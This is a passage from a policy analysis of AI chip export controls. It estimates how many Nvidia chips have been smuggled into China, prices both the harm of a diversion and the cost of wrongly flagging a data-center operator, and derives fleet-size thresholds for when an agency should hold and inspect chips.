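One method estimates how many chips have been diverted from lawful supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this figure to allow for false or overstated claims, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that 25% of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch considers any detection rate from 10% to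 80% plausible, and the total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, usually between 204 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 700,000.

The two medians are close, but this is weak confirmation because both ranges are so wide. Epoch averages the simulated results of the two methods and acknowledges that this narrows the final range. Both methods also rely heavily on investigative journalism, and averaging won't remove an error they share. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

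Epoch took its vendor method from the 2025 CNAS working paper, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the estimate through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
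|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate and Epoch borrowed its method, the three figures are not independent.

A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as shipments passing through a third country, so the gap supports claims of large-scale smuggling but doesn't measure it. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg,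 reports that US officials believe smugglers have moved more than 115,000 chips. No published total appears to cover 2026.

Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of roughly 2 million. A fleet of 758 H100s would add about 0.04% to that total.

### Total harm and added harm

An agency should use added harm for *L*, meaning the harm that the buyer could not have done without the diverted chips. Total harm includes everything the buyer does with those chips, even work that the buyer would have done on other hardware if the diversion had been stopped. If a buyer of 1,000 H100-equivalents could easily have obtained 300 from lawful sources, the diversion adds only 700.

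Chinese chips are the most obvious substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety says on a campaign page that Huawei can make only 200,000 chips a year. Epoch's figure seems better supported, since Epoch breaks production down by memory supply and its figure matches the shipments Huawei reportedly expects.

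A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, a company that loses its smuggled Nvidia chips can replace them only by buying Huawei chips that would have gone to another Chinese buyer. The company may lose little, but China as a whole still loses the full computing power of the smuggled chips. Added harm is therefore close to total harm if the concern is national computing power, but can be much lower if the concern is one well-connected laboratory. Even for that laboratory, Huawei chips are an imperfect replacement. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training.

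Licensed imports are another substitute. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies sought permission to send China 3.4 million of these chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output. A few hundred diverted H200s would have added very little to that, and one could argue that the government had already accepted the harm.

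Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, suppliers had delivered no H200s by May, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then picked up. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those already approved.

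The approvals are therefore a poor guide to what a buyer can obtain now. They also came with conditions that smuggled chips avoid, and the records do not cover Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. In the same month, BIS restricted renting chips abroad. Because buyers have fewer lawful alternatives, a physical diversion in December 2026 probably adds more harm than the same diversion would have in September.

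### Nvidia's claim that diversion is negligible

Nvidia's public position on diversion has shifted several times. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials* reports that Huang, the company's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion". On 1 December Huang told the House committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Two days later he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says computers with its chips are being smuggled*. The remaining dispute is about how much diversion there is and whether it matters.

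Huang still maintains that Nvidia's direct partners are not responsible. He says in Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* that Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia found no evidence of diversion. He also acknowledges that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them see inside some boxes, after which Nvidia stopped shipping to it. A visit that covers only installed servers cannot account for chips still in boxes. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed, although The Business Times notes that the government presented no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

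Exporters' own risk ratings do not help much either in separating risky buyers from safe ones. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that, according to the House committee, every Nvidia and AMD application in its records rated the risk of diversion as "low".

Whether diversion is "insignificant" depends largely on what it is compared with. Export controls aim to limit China's compute, so the relevant comparison is with China's total. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a small share of Nvidia's market, but it is a third of China's compute. The publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought lawfully or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but the total would be negligible only if much of the evidence were wrong.

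Epoch reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they had an equally good lawful alternative. This casts doubt on a separate argument about added harm from Nvidia, which has told reporters that Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips because of Huawei's progress.

All of this concerns smuggling as a whole, but a single small diversion may still do little harm.

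### How the harm changes with time

The harm from a diverted fleet builds gradually. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 1.8 × 10²³ operations a week, so every week an alert goes unread gives the new owner that much more computing.

The first weeks after a diversion usually matter most, because the largest training runs keep growing. In 90 days, the 758 chips can do about 0.5% of a run the size of Grok 4's. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, 90 days on the same chips could cover only 0.1% of the largest run a year later, and 0.02% after two years. The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

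If the harm per week falls steadily by a factor of *G* each year, the fleet has done a share 1 − *G*^(−*t*) of its lifetime harm after *t* years. The table compares this share at the two growth rates with the share for a fleet that does constant harm over an assumed working life of five years.

| Time since diversion | Harm falls fivefold a year | Harm falls 2.5-fold a year | Harm constant for five years |
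|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 6 months | 55% | 37% | 10% |
| 1 year | 80% | 60% | 20% |

If the danger is a rival at the frontier, a three-month delay may reduce the harm the agency can prevent by a third. The delay is measured from when the chips leave their authorized site, which may be well before the alert. A 5% annual failure rate among the chips would matter much less than a fivefold fall in their relative importance.

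Older chips keep their value for some uses. If a weapons laboratory needs a certain level of performance, the size of the latest commercial model doesn't matter to it. Its chips may become more useful over time, because better models and software let the same hardware do more. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware explains part of this. An agency should therefore discount older chips when it is worried about frontier competition, but not when it suspects a military user.

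### Stating the harm in money or ranks

To weigh *L* against the cost of a wrong flag, an agency needs to express both in the same unit, most conveniently money. Any conversion will be rough because damage to national security has no market price. The following estimates for a fleet of 758 H100s are illustrative.

| Method | Assumption | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler's price | $50,000 per H100, as in the reported $120 million order | $38 million |
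| Cost of restoring the US advantage | Ten new US chips' worth of compute for each one diverted | $89 million |
| Value of lost lead time | A one-year lead over China is worth $100 billion | $16 million to $33 million |
| Value of lost lead time | A one-year lead over China is worth $1 trillion | $160 million to $330 million |

The smuggler's price measures only what the chips are worth to the buyer, and the harm to the United States could be higher or lower. The restoration method instead calculates the cost of restoring America's compute lead over China, which Astral Codex Ten estimates at ten to one. Keeping that ratio would require another 7,580 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $89 million at Epoch's rough price of $40,000 for a B300. That figure excludes buildings and electricity.

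The lead-time method uses the logarithmic formula with a Chinese stock of 2 million H100-equivalents. The 758 chips then shorten the US lead by between one and a half and three hours. With the AI Futures Project's smaller estimate of the lead, each figure falls by about two-thirds, and the lowest becomes $6 million. The results for the same fleet therefore range from about $8,000 to more than $400,000 per H100-equivalent, a factor of more than 50. Most of the spread comes from the value assigned to a year's lead, a political judgment that better chip data cannot settle. Any military harm would add to these figures.

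An agency could avoid dollar figures by ranking the possible harm as minor, moderate, serious or severe. Ranks are easier for officials to agree on and are good enough for ordering alerts that are equally likely to be real. They don't show whether a 10% chance of severe harm is worse than a 60% chance of moderate harm. To compare those, officials would need a numerical estimate of how many moderate diversions are as bad as one severe one.

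If the agency measures the harm in money, it should record a low, a central and a high value for *L* and test its decision against each. Often the decision will be the same for all three. Where it changes, finding out who is likely to end up with the chips will probably help more than refining the count.

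## Pricing a wrong flag

The wrong-flag cost, *W*, is the commercial and diplomatic damage from a wrong flag. It excludes the agency's spending on the response, which the agency pays whether the operator is guilty or innocent. Nobody appears to have published a figure for *W*, so an analyst has to estimate it from its parts.

### What a wrong flag costs and who pays

| Cost | Who bears it | What makes it grow |
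|---|---|---|
| Staff and lawyers answering questions | Operator | Mostly fixed per alert |
| Idle chips | Operator and its customers | Chips stopped, and for how long |
| Delayed shipments | Operator and exporter | Size of the order |
| Lost customers | Operator | Chips those customers rented |
| Lost or costlier financing | Operator, sometimes its landlord | Partly fixed, since one breach can affect a whole loan |
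| Lost future sales | Exporter | Orders the operator would have placed |
| Strain with the host government | Both governments | Mostly fixed, higher for state-backed projects |
| Less cooperation with later checks | The agency | Number of later checks |

These costs fall into a fixed part and a part that grows with the fleet:

*W* = *F* + *vn*,

where *F* is the fixed cost of the flag, *n* the number of chips the response affects and *v* the cost per affected chip. Suppose that answering a query takes an operator 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The $4,000 bill is the same for 40 chips as for 4,000, but it comes to $100 a chip in the smaller fleet and $1 in the larger. A physical count adds surprisingly little. At five minutes per eight-chip server, checking 2,000 chips takes about 21 hours, or another $2,100.

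The *n* in this formula often differs from the number of chips counted in the compute at stake, *C*. In the earlier example of 40 silent chips, *C* covered the possible loss of the whole fleet, but the agency can limit its response to the 40. If those chips have broken down, stopping them costs almost nothing because they were already earning no money.

An agency should include the operator's losses in *W*, even though most of them fall outside the United States. Leaving them out would be unfair, and also shortsighted, because operators decide whether to admit inspectors and whose chips to buy next, and they will remember what they lost the last time a flag was wrong.

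### The cost of an idle fleet

Idle time is the easiest cost to calculate for any response that stops chips from working. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a two-week (336-hour) freeze costs 336 × $2.50 = $840 a chip, or $1.68 million for 2,000 chips.

Current prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives the median posted price of an H100 in early November 2026 as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a lower, undated figure of $2.82, which combines listed prices with surveys of contract prices.

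| H100 price | Per hour | Two weeks, one chip | Two weeks, 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.50 | $840 | $1.68 million |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $2.82 | $948 | $1.90 million |
| Sarı, reserved | $3.26 | $1,095 | $2.19 million |
| Sarı, on demand | $3.92 | $1,317 | $2.63 million |
| Nebius list price | $4.50 | $1,512 | $3.02 million |

The on-demand median of $3.92 per GPU-hour is a reasonable default, though large operators rent much of their capacity under contracts at lower, unpublished prices. At the median price, freezing 758 H100s for two weeks would cost about $1 million.

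Newer chips cost more to freeze per chip, but less per unit of computing power. Sarı's median for a B300 is $9.32 an hour, so a two-week freeze costs $3,132 per chip. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100-equivalents, so the freeze costs about $918 per H100-equivalent, 30% less than for an actual H100. An analyst should therefore price a freeze from the chip models involved and not from total TPP.

Rent only approximates the loss. If customers were using 80% of the chips, the freeze on 2,000 H100s would cost $2.1 million instead of $2.63 million. Idle chips also save electricity, but only about $47 each over two weeks, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

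Lost customers could easily outweigh both adjustments. If the freeze drove away the customers who rented 500 of the chips, and the operator needed 60 days to replace them, it would lose another $2.8 million. The current shortage makes a gap that long less likely. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and in November Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings.

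A freeze also gives lenders reason to worry when the chips secure their loans. In July, Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed chips and its customers' contracted payments. Freezing those chips would interrupt the payments and cast doubt on the chips' value as collateral.

A hold on new shipments leaves installed chips running. If it delayed 500 B300s by 30 days, the operator would miss up to $3.4 million in rent, though it would collect some of that later. The exporter may lose little while chips are scarce, since another buyer will probably buy the chips. The exporter's larger risk is that the customer switches to another supplier for good.

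The agency can often avoid idling chips. In May 2026 guidance on an older license requirement, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop ongoing activity. Taking the same approach to alerts would reduce *v* to nearly zero during an investigation, but it would also let a guilty operator keep using the chips.

### Why a public listing costs more than a private query

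A private query involves only the operator and whoever asks, but a public accusation also gives the operator's landlords, lenders, suppliers and customers a reason to leave. The case of the Singapore firm Megaspeed shows how quickly that can happen.

BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, suppliers now need a license to send these firms anything covered by US export controls, and BIS refuses such licenses by default. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* explains that even spare parts may be hard to obtain and that BIS considers any transaction with a listed firm a red flag.

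The next day Malaysia said it would advise all its data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), a secondhand account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the Singapore data-center company DayOne began calling its lenders that day to tell them it was ending its contracts with its tenant Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which rented 18 megawatts.

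At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts could run about 13,000 H100s. If that many chips sat idle for 90 days while their owner looked for another site, the lost rent would be about $110 million, more than 25,000 times the $4,000 cost of answering a query. Speedmatrix may have kept different chips there, and it may find new space sooner, but even a tenth of that loss would be more than 2,500 times the cost of a query.

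The ongoing investigations into Megaspeed have not yet established whether it was wrongly flagged. The case is useful here because Megaspeed's business partners did not wait for proof, and they would probably have treated an innocent company the same way.

Publicity can hurt a company even if it isn't on the Entity List. Freedom Bunker reports that another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, replaced Megaspeed as a tenant in February 2026, after the US investigation became public. Two banks later added wording on export controls and the Entity List to a proposed $6.6 billion loan to Bridge, and that wording could let them declare a default over a violation. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, which US authorities didn't disclose until November 2026. That cut off new chips, but there are no reports that it led any landlord to drop Megaspeed at the time.

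A query can also catch factual mistakes before they spread. BIS listed one of the seven firms, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but the Malaysian authorities replied that it was not a Malaysian entity. The Business Times describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. The dispute over Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had financed Speedmatrix, is more serious. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, calls the listing erroneous and plans to challenge it. Even a successful appeal may not bring back any business partners who left in the meantime.

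### Reactions to general rules

Most published objections to tracking concern general rules and would apply even if no agency ever flagged the wrong operator. They therefore do not belong in *W*, although they show how much trust a wrong flag could damage.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned that rushing complex, unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. In July 2025, CCIA, SIA and other trade associations had asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the proposals before mandating any of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers could exploit a tracking mechanism and that foreign buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers. None of these groups includes an estimate of lost sales in its warning.

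The industry's best example came on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* connects the Chinese concerns to the American tracking bill and reports that Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors. It adds that delay-based location checks need neither. The summons concerned a product's design and a proposed law, and no data center was under suspicion. It is therefore evidence that tracking can make Nvidia less trusted in China, but it doesn't tell us much about how a Malaysian customer would respond to a mistaken query.

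The BIS rule of November 2026 drew a sharper reaction in Southeast Asia. On 17 November, the day after its announcement, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-center boom fell nearly 20%, and shares in YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell almost 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the bank CIMB estimated the rule could cut Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. Malaysia's second finance minister nevertheless said the country would comply.

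Later evidence from Malaysia does not separate the effects of the rule from those of the Megaspeed listing. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a property consultant in Johor, the country's main data-center region, said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out.

### How host governments respond to suspicion

Host governments have so far mostly cooperated when particular companies are suspected, but they want evidence. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that he had yet to see documents showing that data-center tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse."

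Singapore stepped up its own enforcement in response to allegations in early 2025 that local intermediaries had supplied the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It charged three people with customs fraud and issued an advisory to companies, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). A minister said the fraud case was unrelated to DeepSeek, though news reports suggested otherwise. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered in November 2026 to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore.

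That help could be worth a lot to an enforcement agency. Suppose that losing one host government's cooperation lowered the chance of stopping a 758-chip diversion by five percentage points, and one such diversion occurred there each year. If each diversion caused $89 million in harm, the estimate based on restoring the US lead, the expected loss would be about $4.5 million a year. A single wrong flag probably would not end cooperation, so only a fraction of that loss belongs in *F*.

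Relations between the US and Singapore are already somewhat strained. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that investigators had received very little information about Megaspeed's servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at the expense of its partners. If officials in Singapore share that view, they may see a mistaken accusation as another example of this behavior.

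A wrong flag is likely to do the most harm when the project is state-backed, because the host government is then also one of the accused. Singtel, whose largest shareholder is Singapore's state investment company, runs a service called RE:AI that mainly supplies public agencies and researchers. It has 4 megawatts installed, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, which is enough for perhaps 2,900 H100s. Nobody has accused it of diversion. If an agency froze it by mistake for two weeks, the lost rent would be about $3.8 million, but most of the harm would come from interrupting public services and embarrassing a government that had just offered to help with inspections.

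The Gulf has several state-backed projects of this kind, including Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up. There seems to be no public case of a Gulf government responding to a diversion alert against a named operator, so any estimate of the diplomatic damage there is a guess.

### Whether tracking helps honest operators

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking would lower these costs. In a letter covered in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies predict verification will reassure customers and bring faster export approvals and more sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says companies could prove where their chips are, which would let the United States approve more exports. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* opposes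 a government mandate but accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location.

The argument is strongest for alerts about location. An operator whose network change triggered an alert could clear itself the same day with a fast, correctly signed reply, without an inspection. It is weaker for silent chips, because tracking creates the alert but provides no way to dismiss it, so the operator has to rely on repair records or a physical count.

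Tracking also does little to help an operator suspected of renting chips to a barred company. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a YTL data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to The Business Times. YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question". The operator would also need customer records to show who was using the chips.

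Some operators could ask their host government for support. Wong says Singapore knows exactly how data centers there deploy their advanced chips. Malaysia cannot yet offer the same help. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The promise of faster approvals is still untested. Singtel says it re-exports no chips, but under the November rule it still needs licenses that a US-headquartered competitor in the same building may not need. Tracking would benefit operators like Singtel commercially only if BIS took their location records into account in licensing decisions.

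Tracking can also lower the average cost of a wrong flag but raise total costs. Suppose that without tracking, 5% of queries to lawful operators lead to a two-week freeze of 2,000 H100s. If answering each query costs $5,000, the average wrong flag costs about $137,000. If tracking lets most operators clear themselves and only 1% of queries lead to a freeze, the average falls to about $31,000. But if tracking also produces more than 4.4 times as many queries to lawful operators, their total losses rise. An agency can keep most of the benefit by letting operators repeat a failed check or explain a repair before it sends a formal query or anyone else hears of the alert.

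## Calculating the threshold for small and large fleets

An agency should escalate an alert when the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the expected cost of responding. The calculation uses the diversion probability *p*, the harm *L*, the wrong-flag cost *W* and two new quantities. The response cost, *k*, is what the agency spends on a response, whatever it finds. The preventable share, *r*, is the fraction of *L* that the response would avert if the diversion is real. It is below 1 because the new owner will have used the chips before anyone acts, and because inspectors may miss the diversion or be unable to reverse it.

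### Deriving the break-even probability

The agency can respond or do nothing, and the alert can be true or false, so there are four possible costs.

| | Real diversion | No diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |
| Respond | *k* + (1 − *r*)*L* | *k* + *W* |

Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding has an expected cost of *k* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Responding is therefore cheaper when

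*p* × *r* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

The left side is the harm that the agency can expect to prevent. The right side is its own spending plus the expected damage to an innocent operator. Moving all the *p* terms to the left gives *p*(*rL* + *W*) > *k* + *W*, so the break-even probability is

*p*\* = (*k* + *W*) / (*rL* + *W*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for choosing between two actions when one of two possibilities is true. Elkan points out that the best action may be the one that suits the less probable case. An agency can therefore be right to inspect an operator that is probably innocent, just as a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

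Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. He criticizes a widely used set of loan data whose cost table assigns a cost to rejecting a good borrower but none to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. An agency would make a similar mistake if it entered zero as the cost of responding to a real diversion because responding was the right decision. It would still have spent *k* and suffered the part of *L* that it was too late to prevent. In the example below, this error would lower the threshold for a fleet of eight chips from 44% to about 25%.

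If *rL* is smaller than *k*, the formula gives a threshold above 100%. The response would then cost more than it could save even if the diversion were certain, so the agency should not use it.

### One response for four fleets

Nobody appears to have published a schedule of such thresholds for chip-tracking alerts, so the values here are illustrative. The response is to hold and inspect, so the operator's chips stay idle and in place while inspectors count them. The harm is $30,000 per H100-equivalent, half of it preventable. The inspection costs the agency $20,000. A wrong flag costs $50,000 plus $1,000 per chip, about eleven days' rent for an H100 at the median on-demand price. All the chips are H100s, and the whole fleet is both at stake and on hold.

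For eight chips, the preventable harm is 0.5 × 8 × $30,000 = $120,000, and the wrong-flag cost is $50,000 + 8 × $1,000 = $58,000. The threshold is then (20,000 + 58,000) / (120,000 + 58,000), or about 44%.

| Chips | Preventable harm (*rL*) | Wrong-flag cost (*W*) | Threshold (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $120,000 | $58,000 | 44% |
| 64 | $960,000 | $114,000 | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | $30 million | $2.05 million | 6.5% |
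| 50,000 | $750 million | $50.05 million | 6.3% |

The threshold falls steeply between 8 and 64 chips, then barely moves between 2,000 and 50,000. The fixed costs, $70,000 in all, cause the early fall. They are more than half of the preventable harm for eight chips and a negligible fraction of it for 2,000. Once they no longer matter, each extra chip adds $15,000 of preventable harm and $1,000 of wrong-flag cost, and the threshold approaches

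1,000 / (15,000 + 1,000) = 6.25%.

The threshold is within one percentage point of that floor at about 415 chips. With these values, an agency has good reason to treat a single server differently from a room full of servers, but little reason to accept weaker evidence for 50,000 chips than for 2,000.

In the first section's illustrative tracking system, about 15% of alerts were true. At that probability, the agency should hold and inspect any fleet of 45 chips or more. Holding and inspecting eight chips would cost $69,300 and prevent an expected $18,000 of harm. For 2,000 chips, it would cost about $1.8 million and prevent an expected $4.5 million of harm.

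The threshold can change a lot when the agency holds more or fewer chips than are at stake. In the earlier fleet of 4,000, the 40 silent chips put an expected 832 chips at stake. The threshold is about 25% if the agency holds all 4,000. It falls to 0.9% if the agency holds only the 40, provided that inspecting them would also expose a theft of the rest. Otherwise, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

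### When probability times compute is enough

A simpler rule would be to escalate whenever *p* × *C* is large enough, where *C* is the compute at stake. This rule is exact if harm is proportional to compute, *r* and *k* are the same for every alert, and a wrong flag causes no loss beyond the agency's own spending (*W* = 0). The threshold is then *k* / (*rL*). In the example, the agency should respond whenever *p* times the number of chips exceeds 1.33.

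Banks can sometimes use a rule like this. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, assume that investigating a payment and contacting the cardholder costs the same whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The threshold probability of fraud is then that cost divided by the size of the payment. If the check costs €10, a €1,000 payment is worth checking when the probability of fraud is above 1%. They note that a bank could instead use a cost that varies with the inconvenience to the customer.

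The rule also works fairly well if *W* is a fixed sum that is small compared with the preventable harm. If a wrong flag cost $50,000 regardless of fleet size, the agency should respond to any sizable fleet when *p* times the number of chips exceeded about 4.7. A fixed *W* would suit a response that leaves the chips running.

The cutoff of 4.7 expected lost chips fails when the cost of a wrong flag grows with the fleet. Suppose an alert about 50,000 chips has a 1% chance of being true. The expected loss is 500 chips, more than a hundred times the cutoff. But a hold would prevent only $7.5 million of expected harm and cost almost $50 million, and an operator who is 99% likely to be innocent would bear nearly all of that cost.

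Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, a description of a fraud-detection system that Amazon uses, reject the same shortcut for online orders. They call multiplying an order's price by its fraud probability "straightforward (but wrong)", because the store would investigate almost every expensive order and delay honest customers. Their own threshold is

(*c* + *f* + *vm*) / (*vd* + *f* + *vm*),

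where *c* is the cost of an investigation, *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer, *v* the price, *m* the profit margin and *d* the share of the price lost to an undetected fraud. This is the break-even formula with *c* as the response cost, *f* + *vm* as the wrong-flag cost and *vd* as the preventable harm. It levels off too. With a 10% margin and a 90% loss, the threshold for very expensive orders approaches 10%. Amazon's use of the system shows that such a rule is practical where a company sees many orders and later learns which were fraudulent. An export agency will have far fewer confirmed cases to learn from.

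### How the shape of the harm curve changes the threshold

The four thresholds are calculated using the same harm for every chip. If harm per chip is three times as high in the 50,000-chip fleet, because a buyer could use that fleet for a frontier training run, its threshold falls from 6.3% to 2.2%. If harm per chip is a third as high in the 64-chip fleet, its threshold rises from 12.5% to 31%.

Neither change requires an extreme curve. If harm stays at $30,000 per chip for a 1,000-chip fleet, β in the earlier formula *L* = *aC*^β would be about 1.3 for the first change and 1.4 for the second. The table applies the steeper and flatter curves from the section on harm to all four fleets.

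| Chips | Proportional (β = 1) | Rising sharply (β = 1.5) | Flattening (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | Never worthwhile | 5.6% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 38% | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| 50,000 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 32% |

With the sharply rising harm curve, the threshold keeps falling as the fleet grows and never levels off, because harm grows faster than the cost of a wrong flag. Eight chips would never justify an inspection, since it costs $20,000 and could prevent only about $11,000 of harm.

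With the flattening curve, the threshold should rise for large fleets, contrary to the usual advice that more compute justifies a lower one. The agency would need much stronger evidence to hold 50,000 chips than 2,000, because the cost to an innocent operator grows with every chip while the harm does not. An official who believes that small fleets do most of the damage, for instance in military laboratories, should be slower to freeze a very large one. The usual advice is correct only if harm grows at least as fast as the cost of a mistake.

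### Which input moves the answer most

Halving and doubling each input in turn shows where the formula is sensitive.

| Input | Threshold for 8 chips | Threshold for 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 44% | 6.5% |
| Harm per chip, doubled or halved | 26% to 66% | 3.3% to 12.1% |
| Wrong-flag cost per chip, halved or doubled | 43% to 46% | 3.4% to 12.0% |
| Fixed wrong-flag cost, halved or doubled | 35% to 56% | 6.4% to 6.6% |
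| Response cost, halved or doubled | 38% to 55% | 6.4% to 6.5% |

For a small fleet, the threshold depends on every input except the wrong-flag cost per chip. For a large fleet, the fixed costs hardly matter, and the threshold depends on the ratio between the preventable harm per chip and the wrong-flag cost per chip.

The cost of idling a chip is much better known than the harm per chip, because rental prices are public. Estimates of harm in the earlier section ranged from about $8,000 to more than $400,000 per H100-equivalent. Across that range, the threshold for 2,000 chips falls from 21% to 0.5%. Idling a chip might cost $900 for a short hold in a soft market and $2,700 if customers also leave, which puts the threshold between 5.9% and 15%. The threshold is therefore most sensitive to harm per chip. The example uses $30,000, which is toward the low end of the harm estimates, so this input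 is more likely to make the four thresholds too high than too low.

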